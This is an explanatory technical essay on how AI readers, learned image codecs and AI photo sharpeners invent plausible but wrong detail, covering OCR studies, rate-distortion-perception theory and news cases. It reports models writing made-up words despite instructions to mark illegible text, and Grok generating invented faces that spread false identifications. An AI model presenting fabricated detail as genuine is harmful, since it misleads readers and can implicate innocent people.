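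The language model has a strong prior about which words are likely. Suppose a page contains the misspelling "goverment". If "government" is 1,000 times as common, and the evidence from the image favours the misspelling by 200 to 1, the posterior odds still favour "government" by 5 to 1. Correcting the word would be right on most such pages, but it introduces an error on this one. If the model extracted sharper evidence from the image, favouring the misspelling by 10,000 to 1, the posterior odds would favour the misspelling by 10 to 1.

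This prior often helps. In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) tested 13 vision-language models and four traditional OCR systems on 175 pages of microfilm, mostly typewritten, from the Uruguayan dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. The best vision-language model had a median character error rate of 1.72%, against 5.74% for the best traditional system. The averages were much closer, at 11.17% for the vision-language model and 10.23% for the traditional system, because the vision-language model occasionally failed badly on a page. Gardella and colleagues also note that names and dates are more prone to invented readings, since the surrounding text does less to determine them.

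### Text that nobody can read

Unlike the scanner, a vision-language model can write that a passage is illegible. Where they could choose the instructions, Gardella and colleagues told the models not to invent missing text and to write "[ilegible]" where they could not read the page. In a region of one page with no recoverable text, most of the models wrote plausible words anyway. Different models wrote different words, which suggests that the words came from the models' priors and not from the image. Gardella and colleagues give examples but no count, so we know that the failure happens but not how often.

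*Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of 400 images of identity cards, receipts and invoices with some characters blurred or covered. A model had to copy the clear characters and any damaged ones that a person could still recognise, and leave a space for the rest. The score measures how closely the answer matches the correct one, with 100 as a perfect match. GPT-4o scored 30.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 35.0, while a much smaller model that the researchers had trained for the task scored 58.1.

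These scores do not measure how often the models invent characters. GPT-4o scored only 22.8 on the clear characters, lower than on the unclear ones, so something besides guessing must have lowered its scores. The specially trained model's training data also included receipts from a collection that supplied part of the test. Comparing versions of that model is more informative. Its score on unclear characters was 44.2 when training rewarded only the clear characters, and 61.3 when training rewarded the clear characters, the unclear ones and the final answer together.

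Training can also reward a model for guessing, as *Hawkeye* (2026) acknowledges. The paper's system for reading barely legible text in video was trained with one automatic transcript for each whole video, so the label for a blurred frame could contain words that were no longer visible in it.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested three leading vision-language models on 2,079 questions, many of them unanswerable from the material supplied. With standard instructions, the models answered nearly all of the unanswerable questions. They tended to decline when a page was absent but attempted an answer when it was degraded. An extreme instruction to abstain raised the score on unanswerable questions from 1% to 41%, so the models had some usable signal of doubt that standard instructions did not bring out.

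Unreadable text is the closest match to the theorem in this area. As with the smudge that could hide a 6 or an 8, any word the model writes is a guess, and it has to look like ordinary writing to pass as genuine. Whether a marker for illegible text is unrealistic depends on what the output is compared with. Letters and invoices rarely contain one, but a careful archivist's transcripts contain many. A model trained on such transcripts could mark the gap and still produce realistic output.

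### Text that anyone can read

Models sometimes change text that is easy to read. Gardella and colleagues found transcripts in which a model had replaced one person's name with another's, or one country with another, and the original was plainly legible in most of these examples. Models also added names to lists that were easy to read.

*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 1,455 clean, computer-generated pages in English, Chinese and Korean. The researchers altered about 5% of the characters by shuffling the letters inside words, swapping in lookalike letters or substituting random ones. The altered text was the correct answer, so any repair counted as an error.

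Their most direct measurement used a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B. They highlighted one word on each of 500 English pages and asked the model to read it. The model restored the original word in 4.9% of the shuffled cases and 6.0% of the lookalike cases, but never when the letters were random. It restored 8% to 10% of shuffled words with four to six letters, but none with eight or more. The model copied only 69% of the shuffled words exactly, compared with 96% of the unaltered ones, so most of its errors on shuffled words were not restorations of the original.

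Lee and colleagues found that the model gave more weight to a part of the image when the letters there were altered, so it was not simply skipping over them. It restored the original word mainly when its internal representations of the altered and original words were close.

On whole English pages, the alterations raised the word error rate of two traditional programs, Tesseract and docTR, by at most 0.7 percentage points, but raised that of one vision-language model, InternVL3.5-4B, by up to 6.9 points. Errors also spread to unaltered words, where Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate rose from 0.40% to 2.93%. However, the error rate of Gemini 3 Flash, also a vision-language model, rose by at most 0.23 points in English, so a reader that contains a language model does not necessarily rewrite the text.

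How much of the image the model retains also makes a difference. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-OCR, which compresses a page into a small number of visual tokens before a language model writes the text. They tested three of its compression settings on 112 English pages, first with the normal text, then with key words replaced by absurd ones, and then with random letters throughout.

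| Setting | Normal text | Absurd words | Random letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny (most compressed) | 88.0% | 76.8% | 19.8% |
| Small | 95.2% | 91.6% | 42.1% |
| Base (least compressed) | 97.9% | 97.3% | 61.7% |

Absurd words lowered the precision of the output by 11 points in the Tiny setting and by less than one point in the Base setting, as one would expect if the language model fills in whatever the compressed image leaves out. In one example, the model read "Squeaker" as "Square". PaddleOCR-v5, a traditional program, still reached 89.5% precision on random letters.

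The collapse on random letters is weaker evidence of guessing than it looks. The sample output that Liang and colleagues print is mostly a garbled version of the input, not a set of plausible words. Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, raise the same difficulty about their own test on Ancient Greek and Arabic. Altering characters raised the error rates of five vision-language models by 11 to 42 percentage points, and those of two traditional systems by 3 to 6. The vision-language models might have been repairing the text, or they might be worse at reading unfamiliar strings of letters.

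Karamolegkou and colleagues compared how probable each piece of the Greek output was with and without the image. For olmOCR-2-7B, the image contributed less to wrong but fluent words than to confusions between similar letters, which fits the model guessing from its prior expectations about text. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the image contributed more to the fluent errors than to the letter confusions, so the same kind of wrong word can have different causes in different models.

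*LinguDistill* (2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison, because it starts from a small vision-language model and strengthens its language ability. On 50 items where the correct answer was meaningless text, the strengthened model failed on 11 and an ordinarily trained version failed on four. The strengthened model read "PEAEC" as "peace" and shortened numbers, reading 5.04 as 5 and 25.9 as 25. The samples are small, but the difference is in the same direction as the other results.

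The theorem does not force errors on legible text, because the page still contains the correct characters. DeepSeek-OCR's Tiny setting is a partial exception because it passes so little of the image to the language model that the model must sometimes guess. However, the designers chose that limit, and the Base setting loosens it.

Archives have to choose which kind of transcription error to accept. *Lighthouse* (2026) describes a digital assistant for civil rights archives. Its developers already had poor transcripts of handwritten papers, made with older software in 2018. In pilot tests, language models that accept images produced fluent and broadly accurate transcripts but were less reliable on the names of people, organisations and places. The developers kept the old transcripts and cleaned them up.

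### Reading the same word five times

A system can also withhold readings that look unreliable. *Geometric Risk Control for Vision-Language Model OCR* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives a model the same cropped word five times, once unchanged and four times slightly shifted, cropped or resized. The system releases a reading only if enough of the five answers agree and the others are close to it. On 3,000 word images, one small model produced about 101 severe errors without this check. With it, the system withheld 10.5% of the readings and released about one severe error. A filter based on the model's confidence withheld about as many readings, but its rate of severe errors was more than 60 times as high.

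A severe error here is an answer that needs at least twice as many corrections as the true word has characters, usually because the model wrote far too much. Smaller mistakes often got through the check. Of the released readings, 23.3% still contained an error, compared with about 30% before the check.

Repeated readings catch mistakes that change when the image moves slightly. They would miss a digit that the model misreads the same way every time, just as repeated scans on Kriesel's WorkCentre 7535 would have shown the same wrong room sizes.

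## Image compression that rewrites small details

A *codec* is a program that compresses an image into a small file and later rebuilds the image from it. Xerox's scanners did this by reusing stored patches of print. A learned codec uses neural networks trained on photographs, and the network that rebuilds the picture fills in missing detail with what such pictures usually contain. Unlike software that sharpens a blurred number plate, a codec starts with the original and discards part of it to save space, so its designers have some choice over what to lose.

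### From photograph to file and back

Ordinary JPEG splits a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of fixed wave patterns, and rounds off the amounts. As Hofer and Böhme explain, a learned codec follows the same outline but replaces the fixed steps with trained networks:

1. An encoder network turns the image into a grid of numbers, the *latent representation*.
2. The codec rounds these numbers, which is the step that loses information.
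3. Another network predicts how likely each rounded value is. Likely values get short codes and unlikely ones get long codes: a value with probability p costs about −log₂ p bits, so one with probability 1/8 costs 3 bits.
4. A decoder network turns the rounded numbers back into an image.

Suppose a small 6 and a small 8 differ in only one latent number, 2.8 for the 6 and 3.2 for the 8. Both round to 3, so the two compressed files are identical, and no decoder can recover which digit the photograph contained.

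The decoder's training determines what it does with such a file. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Latent Video Compression*, write the training objective of a codec with a realism term as

loss = rate + α · distortion + β · d(genuine, output)

where d is a divergence between the outputs and genuine images, and α and β set how much each term counts. If β is zero and distortion means squared error, the best response to the ambiguous 3 is a faint overlap of 6 and 8. Genuine photographs don't contain such overlaps, so a larger β pushes the decoder towards a clean digit. The realism term does not involve the original, so it gives the decoder no help in choosing the right digit.

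HiFiC, the codec that altered a printed number in Hofer and Böhme's test, gets its realism from a GAN's critic network. CDC is a diffusion codec whose latent representation guides the decoder as it removes noise.

These codecs can save a lot of space. In a user study, Guo and colleagues found that their video codec rivalled the latest neural codecs at nearly half the bitrate. However, viewers comparing how good two videos look don't check whether the telephone number on a shop sign has changed.

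### The smallest file for a given accuracy and realism

Blau and Michaeli (2019), in *Rethinking Lossy Compression*, added file size to their tradeoff between distortion and realism. They define the *rate-distortion-perception function* as

R(D, P) = min I(X; X̂) over all p(x̂ | x) with E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ D and d(p_X, p_X̂) ≤ P

Here I(X; X̂) is the mutual information, the average number of bits the output carries about the original. R(D, P) is a lower limit on the rate of any codec whose average distortion is at most D and whose outputs are within P of genuine data. Without the constraint set by P, it becomes the rate-distortion function that Claude Shannon introduced in the 1950s.

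Blau and Michaeli prove that relaxing the requirement for either accuracy or realism never raises the required rate. They also show that, for nearly every distortion measure, perfect realism requires a higher rate at some levels of distortion. A perfect copy doesn't need this higher rate because it is already realistic. A larger file can improve either accuracy or realism without changing the other.

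For squared error they also prove that

R(D, 0) ≤ R(D/2, ∞)

Perfect realism at a fixed rate never requires more than twice the minimum mean squared error. Replacing the decoder of the most accurate codec at that rate with one that uses posterior sampling makes the outputs perfectly realistic and doubles the error. The encoder is unchanged, so the file stays the same size.

*An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* gives the exact answer for a source of independent, normally distributed numbers with variance 1. At R bits per number, the lowest error with perfect realism is

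D = 2^(−2R) + (1 − √(1 − 2^(−2R)))²

The first term is the lowest error any codec can reach at that rate. The second is the error added by scaling the outputs of the codec that reaches this minimum so that their variance matches the real data's variance of 1.

| Bits per number | Lowest error | Lowest error with perfect realism | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0625 | 0.0635 | 2% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.268 | 7% |
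| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.586 | 17% |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 1.28 | 47% |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 100% |

With half a bit, the errors are the same as in the earlier example of a number hidden in equally strong noise. With a tenth of a bit, the realistic output is less accurate than always guessing zero, which requires no file and has an error of 1.

A photograph has many components, from broad areas of light and dark to fine detail, and a codec divides its bits among them. The *Overview* explains that the most accurate codec gives no bits to components that vary by less than a certain amount, so the finest detail disappears. If the output must also look real, the best codec gives at least some bits to every component, because it has to show fine detail anyway and a few bits make that detail more accurate. Small print depends on the components that get few bits, which is where requiring realism adds the most error.

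### Four possible files for ten digits

Blau and Michaeli trained 98 encoder-decoder pairs on handwritten digits, varying the file size and the weight on realism. At 2 bits per digit, only four different files are possible, and the pairs trained for accuracy alone returned four blurred shapes. The decoders trained for realism also received random noise, and every digit they produced was crisp and different from the others, but most were the wrong digit.

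If the ten digits are equally common and there are only four possible compressed files, a decoder that always prints a clean digit is right at most 40% of the time. The tiny file size therefore causes most of these errors, and the realism term determines whether they appear as blur or as a neatly written wrong digit.

### Randomness shared by encoder and decoder

The figures for normally distributed numbers assume that realism is judged one number at a time. A stricter requirement is that whole sequences of outputs follow the same distribution as genuine sequences. The *Overview* gives the lowest error under this requirement as exactly twice the minimum without a realism requirement, or 0.5 at one bit and 1.74 at a tenth of a bit, unless the encoder and decoder share randomness. With unlimited shared randomness, it falls back to 0.268 and 1.28.

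Shared randomness is a series of coin tosses that the encoder and decoder both know but that takes up no space in the file. They could generate the same tosses from a seed agreed in advance. The decoder could also toss its own coins, so it isn't obvious why sharing them should help. Hussein, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Constructive Approaches to Perception-Aware Lossy Source Coding*, explain why with the example of a random point on a circle of radius 1 and a file of one bit.

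Without shared randomness, the best use of the bit is to record whether the point is in the left or the right half. The most accurate output is the average position in that half, which lies inside the circle and has a mean squared error of 0.595. Realistic outputs must lie on the circle and together cover it evenly, so when the bit means "right", the decoder must pick a point at random from the whole right half. This doubles the error to 1.189.

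Both sides can also share one coin toss. On heads, the bit records the left or right half, and on tails it records the upper or lower half. If the toss is heads and the bit means "right", the decoder picks only from the quarter of the circle around the rightmost point. The four possible quarters still cover the circle evenly, so realism remains perfect. Each output is closer to the middle of the correct half, and the error drops to 0.854.

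Only the average improves. If the original is at the top of the circle and the toss is heads, the output is at least 45 degrees away from it.

*Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (Stavrou, Serra and Kountouris, 2026) describes unlimited shared randomness as an idealisation. Real systems have finite seeds, and GAN-based codecs use small seeds or decoders with no randomness. The lowest error a real codec can achieve, judged on whole sequences, therefore lies between the two sets of figures.

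### Brake lights, church crosses and telephone numbers

Hofer and Böhme use the word *miscompression* for a detail that a person would describe differently after compression. They compressed 552 images from three standard collections with five learned codecs, inspected the results by eye, and sorted the miscompressions into three categories. All five codecs produced miscompressions, though not in every image. Pictures of a single large object against a plain background were less prone to them.

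| Category | What differs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Amplitude | Brightness, colour or strength of fine detail | A car's brake lights go out; a church tower loses its cross; people vanish from a park |
| Geometry | Position, angle or scale | A person's nose and chin point in a different direction; a leaf looks like a crack in the floor |
| Shape | Outline | An 8 on a camera lens becomes a 6; arrow-shaped traffic lights become round |

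A change in any category can also carry a *symbol* flag, which marks high impact. The flag covers changes to letters, numerals, road signs, watch hands, wedding rings and anything else with a specific meaning to the people who see it. The traffic light qualifies because a round green light usually lets drivers go in any direction, while a green arrow limits them to the direction it points.

HiFiC changed a printed number from 2264-7668 to 2254-7664. Eight decimal digits contain about 27 bits of information, or less than four bytes, and the HiFiC file was 159 kilobytes. The file had ample room for the correct number, so the limit on rate, distortion and realism did not force this error. The codec's training did not give those pixels more weight than others.

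The theorem helps explain why the error looked so clean. Once the file no longer has the information to tell an 8 from a 4, a decoder trained for realism has to output one of them. HiFiC still preserved six of the eight digits in the crop, while a reader could be sure of only a few in the equally small JPEG file. A careful reader would learn more from the HiFiC version if it also showed which digits were doubtful.

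Realism cannot explain every miscompression. Three of the five codecs had no generative decoder but still produced miscompressions. A version of CDC trained without a learned measure of perceptual similarity removed the cross from the church. Averaging can also remove a small object, such as a brake light whose few red pixels are blended into the bodywork of the car.

CDC was more likely than HiFiC to destroy text visibly, which Hofer and Böhme regard as the safer failure. They don't give a count, and the two codecs produced files of different sizes, so this isn't evidence that diffusion codecs are safer in general. Changing the random noise that CDC starts from did not get rid of its miscompressions.

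### Why people suspect editing

In *When the Codec Hallucinates*, Hofer and Böhme (2026) showed 115 people pairs of images. Each pair had an original on the left and another version of it on the right, usually a JPEG, a miscompression, or a learned-codec image that kept the original's meaning. Anyone who noticed a difference rated on a six-point scale whether it could cause a misunderstanding and what had caused the difference.

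Compared with other versions of the same scene, a miscompression moved the average ratings for misunderstanding and deliberate editing about one step each towards "certainly", and the rating for accidental distortion 0.7 steps away from it. JPEG damage had the opposite effect on all three ratings.

The participants were mostly young computer science students, and Hofer and Böhme chose the examples by hand, partly because miscompressions are rare. The study measures how people react to such changes when they see them next to the original, which someone who receives a photograph normally doesn't have. Even with the original on the screen, only 64% of participants noticed any difference in a picture where compression had changed open window shades to closed ones.

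If two people find that their copies of a photograph differ, one may accuse the other of doctoring it. Software might not be able to tell who is right. *Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?* (2024) reports that images decoded with JPEG AI, a new learned format, contain frequency patterns that resemble those of synthetic images but are weaker.

The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content, but exempts systems that do not substantially alter the input or its meaning. Hofer and Böhme point out that it is still undecided whether a codec that occasionally changes a digit qualifies for this exemption.

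### How much text and how many faces survive

Recent measurements show large losses of text at high compression, but they mostly do not distinguish incorrect text from illegible text. The *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) tests encoder-decoder pairs used in image generators, which work much like a learned codec but do not save files. Text recognition software reads each rebuilt document, and a score near 1 means that the text matches the original. At the strongest compression, competing models scored between 0.07 and 0.57, while the new model scored 0.86, which the report attributes to training on many text-rich documents and synthetic text. Pixel accuracy only imperfectly predicted how well the text was preserved.

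Text in street scenes is harder to preserve. In *TextBoost*, Wang, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested codecs at about 0.03 bits per pixel, roughly a fifteenth of the rate at which HiFiC changed the printed number. They ran text-reading software on the rebuilt images and reported an F1 score, which is high only if the software finds most of the real words and adds few false ones. On one collection of photographs, the best existing codec scored 0.18 and their own scored 0.34, so even the better codec lost most of the text.

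*Gone With the Bits* (2025) tests for racial bias by running a facial-feature classifier on compressed portraits. According to Hofer and Böhme's summary, the codecs commonly made African-American faces look more Caucasian, while Caucasian faces largely kept their features. A change to a face is harder to verify than a change to a digit, because there is no agreed way to read a face.

*Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) reports a more favourable result for portraits compressed to about a kilobyte or less. JPEG AI kept more of the facial structure than conventional codecs, which preserved skin tone but softened the texture. The paper's own learned codec slightly shifted the tone of darker skin at 512 bytes. Learned codecs can therefore preserve a face better than older ones at very small file sizes, but average results can hide a change that affects one group more.

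None of these figures measures how often substitution errors occur. Measuring that would require counting the words or digits that changed but stayed clear and readable, separately from those that became illegible, in an ordinary sample of photographs. Hofer and Böhme use 552 images to show that such errors happen, and they describe building the larger annotated collection needed to count them as the next step.

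### Sending the words with the picture

Wang and colleagues tried to protect text by making an existing codec spend more bits on the parts of the image that contain it. This improved the text but noticeably worsened the rest of the picture, because the total file size was fixed.

Their own method, TextBoost, takes advantage of how little space words need:

1. Before compression, text recognition software reads the original and records each word and its position.
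2. The encoder keeps only the small words, since large lettering usually survives, and compresses them as ordinary text.
3. The decoder draws those words in the right places on a black background.
4. A further network uses this drawing to sharpen the matching parts of the rebuilt image, taking the colours from the image itself.

TextBoost raised the score for locating text on another collection from 0.25 to 0.40 at about the same bit rate, counting the extra text, without reducing overall accuracy. Wang and colleagues avoided a generative decoder because, they argued, its randomness makes fine detail less reliable.

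The method depends on the software correctly reading the text in the original image. If the software finds no text, the decoder falls back on ordinary compression. A misread word is more dangerous, because the decoder receives the wrong letters and its network is trained to make them sharp. The reader would then see a clear but incorrect word, caused by a reading error made before compression.

A more general difficulty is deciding which changes matter. In *A Synonymous Variational Perspective on the Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff*, Liang, Niu and colleagues (2026) propose that a decoder may return any image from a set of acceptable equivalents, rather than having to recover the original. They derive a realism term mathematically from this premise. The approach makes sense for grass, where nobody needs every blade in its place. For a telephone number, the acceptable set contains only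 images with the same digits, and the codec's designers have to find a way to build that requirement into the training.

### JPEG AI

The JPEG committee published JPEG AI in 2025. It is the first international image standard based on end-to-end learning, and the committee expects it to benefit fields from cloud storage to visual surveillance. Hofer and Böhme warned in 2024 that learned compression was not ready for surveillance or self-driving cars, and they were worried that the case for the new standard included both. Their 2026 paper adds that miscompressions still have limited real-world effect because the technology is not yet widely used. However, a July 2025 post announced the first JPEG AI encoder and decoder on a mobile phone.

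According to *Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?*, JPEG AI's training minimises rate and distortion, so unlike HiFiC it has no critic network pushing it towards invented detail. More of its errors should therefore be visible. *JPEG AI Image Compression Visual Artifacts* (2024) offers some support for this. It presents 46,440 flaws found by compressing 350,000 photographs with pre-release versions of JPEG AI. Of these flaws, 26,963 are in text, and the example the paper prints is text that has become harder to read. These numbers do not give an error rate for the finished standard, because the search covered several versions and quality settings and looked for places where JPEG AI did worse than a conventional codec. Hofer and Böhme also used JPEG AI's reference software as one of four codecs to find examples for their user study.

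JPEG AI's developers describe faithfulness in terms of image quality. *An Overview of the JPEG AI Learning-Based Image Coding Standard* (Esenlik, Wu et al., 2025) lists high-fidelity reconstruction among the essential requirements that the standard meets. During development, the committee judged quality with seven measures of visual similarity between the rebuilt image and the original, none of which tests whether a number in the image still reads the same.

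A single JPEG AI file can also produce slightly different pictures, depending on the decoder. The standard defines three decoders for devices of different power. They must recover exactly the same numbers from the file, but the images their networks make from those numbers can differ. Esenlik and colleagues present this as useful freedom for manufacturers. Anyone using a photograph as evidence, however, would need to keep the file and record which decoder produced the picture.

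The standard gives encoders even more freedom, since they can use any method that produces a valid file. It also lets them give chosen regions higher quality. A manufacturer could therefore adopt Hofer and Böhme's proposal to look for miscompressions while the original is still available and use more bits wherever one appears. For text, a phone could decode its own file before sending it, run character recognition on the original and the decoded image, and compare the results. It would have to repeat the check for each of the three decoders, or restrict the file to the ones it had checked.

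## News photographs sharpened by AI

People who sharpen a news photograph usually want to see something the camera didn't record, such as a suspect's face or an object in somebody's hand. They have only the blurred frame to work from, whereas the designers of a codec have the original image and choose what to discard.

On 11 September 2025 the FBI released stills from a stairwell security camera, showing a "person of interest" in the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk at a Utah university. Users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to enhance them. PolitiFact's *Image altered by AI led to false claims about shooter* reports that Grok gave the man a different face and changed the shape of his sunglasses. It also replaced the US flag and what looked like an eagle on his shirt with a white patch of random shapes. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Utah, shared one of the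 altered pictures, with Grok's watermark, as a "clearer image of the suspect". It later edited the post to say that the picture appeared to be AI-enhanced.

The next day the authorities released a mugshot of the man they accused, 22-year-old Tyler Robinson. People on TikTok and X compared it with Grok's picture, pointed to the chin, nose and mouth, and argued that the two pictures showed different men. The faces did differ, but these people had mistaken Grok's picture for the FBI's.

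### Minneapolis, January 2026

In January 2026 an agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. He wore a mask in the eyewitness videos, and within hours X users were asking Grok to "unmask" him. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) prints the masked frame beside Grok's version, which shows a whole face. The picture spread with the name Steve Grove. By the next morning people were turning their anger on at least two men with that name, the owner of a gun shop in Missouri and the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*. Neither had any link to the shooting, and news organisations identified the agent as Jonathan Ross. CP24's *Here’s how AI enhanced photos created fake news surrounding the Minnesota shootings* (2026) partly blames the picture for the false identification. But NPR could not find out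 where the name came from, so the invented face may only have made an existing rumour more convincing.

Later that month, federal agents shot and killed Alex Pretti, an intensive care nurse, in the same city. The footage is blurry at the crucial moment, and somebody used AI to sharpen one frame. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) compares the sharpened image with the video. The general shapes match, but in the sharpened image a kneeling agent's head and hands are missing, a leg merges into a gun on the ground, and a boot in the corner looks like a rock or a block of muddy ice.

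AFP's *'Misrepresent reality'* (2026) reports that Senator Dick Durbin displayed this picture during a speech in the US Senate. His office said the next day that staff had not realised in time that the image had been edited. Some social media users also took the picture as proof that Pretti was holding a weapon in his right hand, but the verified footage shows a phone.

In August 2026 the *New York Post* published a supposed picture of the gunman in a shooting at an Idaho restaurant, crediting an X user who had described it as "enhanced". Tuquero (2026), in *Alleged images of In-N-Out gunman Chad Williams have signs of AI manipulation*, found a less detailed version on Facebook and Reddit with the same pose, wall and bush. The face in the sharper version did not match a photograph of the gunman that a law enforcement source had confirmed to ABC News. Tuquero found no credible news report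 containing the less detailed version, so it may not be genuine either.

### Why a blurred face comes back as somebody else's

A small or blurred face could belong to many people. Suppose a camera records a man's face only 12 pixels wide, and 1,000 men in the region would leave much the same smudge. Without other evidence, each has a 0.1% probability of being the man in the photograph. A sharpener that picks one at random is wrong 99.9% of the time, and so is one that always returns the same candidate. Producing a realistic face does not reduce accuracy in identifying the man, because the smudge was not enough to identify him, but the viewer almost always sees a stranger's face instead of a smudge.

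Android Authority shows eight versions of one person that the same algorithm produced. The eyes, eyebrows, hairlines and facial structure vary slightly. People recognise one another by such small differences, so viewers could take each version for a different man.

A mask removes even more information. The visible eyes and forehead give some indication of age and skin colour, but the nose, mouth and jaw come almost entirely from the model's prior. Giancarlo Fiorella of the investigative group Bellingcat told CP24 that such tools fill the gap using other faces they have learned from. Hany Farid, who studies digital images at the University of California, Berkeley, warned NPR that an enhanced face can be clear and still be useless for identifying anyone.

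The result also depends on the type of tool. A restoration model learns from pairs of sharp and degraded images, and its output normally keeps the layout of the input. Designers can also require that shrinking the output reproduces the input exactly, as Bahat and Michaeli did with the number plate. A chatbot that generates images uses the photograph and the user's words to guide a new picture, which need not match the original in every detail. When one user asked Grok to improve the quality of an FBI still, the man in the new picture looked like Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president.

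*Hallucination Score* defines a hallucination as any content in the sharpened picture that could not plausibly have been present in the input. This definition makes it possible to identify some of these errors without the original. The flag and eagle on the shirt are hallucinations whoever the man was, because they would not blur into a white patch. A faithful restoration of a masked man would show a sharper mask, so the request to "unmask" someone goes beyond restoration.

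Blau and Michaeli's theorem explains only some of the errors. It applies to the agent's covered face and to any part of the suspect's face that the security camera did not resolve. It does not explain the shirt, whose design was visible in the input, or the headless agent, since real photographs of kneeling people normally include their heads. The picture of the headless agent was both inaccurate and unrealistic, so a better tool could have improved it in both respects.

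### Judging the output next to its input

In Blau and Michaeli's guessing game, the judge sees only the output. *Looks Too Good To Be True* (Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter game in which the judge also sees the degraded input. Grok's version of the FBI image might pass for a photograph on its own, but a judge who could compare it with the original would notice that the flag was missing.

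In the earlier example of a number hidden in equally strong noise, dividing the noisy value Y by √2 gave perfectly realistic outputs with only 17% more squared error than the minimum. A judge who also sees Y can tell these outputs from true originals, because the rule always gives 1.41 when Y is 2, while the originals for that input are scattered around 1. Perfect realism in this stricter sense requires posterior sampling, which has twice the minimum squared error.

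Cohen and colleagues replace squared error with *uncertainty*, meaning how unpredictable the error remains to someone who has the input. They measure it by *entropy power*,

N = e^(2h/n) / (2πe)

where h is the entropy of the error given the input, and n is the number of pixel values. For a single normally distributed number, N is simply the variance. The *inherent uncertainty*, N(X | Y), is the entropy power of the original itself once the input is known. It measures the information that the camera lost for good. They then define

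U(P) = min N(X̂ − X | Y) over all p(x̂ | y) with d(X, X̂ | Y) ≤ P

so U(P) is the lowest uncertainty any system can reach at a given level of realism. They use a particular divergence for d, the Rényi divergence of order ½, and find that U(P) is at least η(P) times the inherent uncertainty, where

η(P) = 2a − √((2a − 1)² − 1), with a = e^(2P/n)

η is close to 1 when realism is very poor and rises to 2 when realism is perfect. This factor of two and the doubled squared error of posterior sampling both arise because the entropy power of the difference between two independent draws is at least the sum of their entropy powers.

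For the noisy number, the posterior variance is 0.5, which is the inherent uncertainty. A system that outputs the posterior mean has an expected squared error of 0.5. Adding random noise with half the posterior's standard deviation raises the error to 0.625. Adding noise with the full standard deviation makes the output perfectly realistic but raises the error to 1.

Cohen and colleagues stress that the tradeoff gets harsher for larger images. At P = 1, the formula gives a factor of 1.04 for a single number, 1.75 for 100 pixel values and 1.97 for 10,000. Part of this increase occurs because P adds up over the whole picture, so keeping it fixed for a larger image requires a closer match in each pixel.

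A sharpened picture can have low uncertainty and still be wrong. If a sharpener always returns the same face for a given blurred input, the entropy of its error equals the inherent uncertainty, even when the face belongs to the wrong man, because shifting every possible error by a fixed amount does not change the entropy. Cohen and colleagues treat hallucination as uncertainty, which suits a system that draws a new face each time but not one that repeats the same mistake.

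In one test, algorithms ranging from EDSR, which aims for accuracy, to ESRGAN and diffusion models enlarged a standard set of photographs fourfold, and three automatic scorers rated the quality of the results. No algorithm combined low uncertainty with high quality, and among those that came closest to doing so, small gains in quality came with large increases in uncertainty. Higher uncertainty also went with higher distortion. The same pattern appeared when diffusion models performed *inpainting*, or filling in a missing region of a picture, which is the task that "unmasking" most resembles.

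These experiments support the theory only loosely. Measuring the entropy of whole images is impractical, so Cohen and colleagues plotted an upper bound on the uncertainty, though they got similar results when they estimated entropy directly on patches of 9 by 9 pixels. The quality scores were based on each output alone, without its input, so the experiments did not test the stricter kind of realism that the theorem is about.

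### Measuring invented detail

Two recent measures try to grade invented detail directly. One is the grade from 1 to 5 in *Hallucination Score*, where 5 means little or no hallucination. For the other, Ryou, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *VHA*, break the comparison with the original into many small questions:

1. A vision-language model looks at the original and writes short questions and answers about its objects, text, colours, edges and textures.
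2. The model calculates how probable each answer is when it looks at the original, and again when it looks at the sharpened picture. A drop suggests that the sharpener lost or changed something.
3. It repeats the process with questions about the sharpened picture. An answer that is much less probable for the original suggests that the sharpener added something.
4. The two results add up to a score, and lower is better.

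To test the method, 200 people rated hallucination in 540 pictures that six generative models had sharpened from 90 photographs. The new score had a rank correlation of 0.62 with their average ratings. The same vision-language model reached 0.54 when given the *Hallucination Score* instructions. The similarity and quality measures that researchers normally report are poor at detecting invented detail. The best of them reached only 0.28, and PSNR reached 0.16.

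Both papers tested plain enlargement (bicubic interpolation) and two of the same generative models on versions of one photograph collection, RealSR.

| Method | *Hallucination Score* (higher is better) | Ryou and colleagues' score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain enlargement | 4.56 | 0.99 |
| StableSR | 3.22 | 1.44 |
| SeeSR | 2.92 | 1.34 |

Plain enlargement scores best on both measures, as expected, since it adds no new detail. The measures rank the generative models differently, and the ranking by Ryou and colleagues' score reverses on a second collection, so small differences between models mean little.

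Ryou and colleagues count lost content as hallucination too, so plain enlargement does not score zero. A sign too blurred to read raises the score, as does a sign that shows the wrong word, so the score is less useful for finding substitution errors.

Training can reduce invented detail, depending on what it rewards. *Hallucination Score* reports retraining SeeSR in several ways on another test set, where it began with a hallucination grade of 2.99. Rewarding it for pixel accuracy and an automatic quality rating raised its PSNR from 23.68 to 25.63 decibels and its quality rating from 69 to 75, but its hallucination grade fell to 1.61, so a system can improve on both of the usual measures while inventing much more. Rewarding it for the quality rating and for matching the original in the features of an image-recognition network raised the grade to 3.85 and slightly improved the quality rating,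 but lowered PSNR to 23.02.

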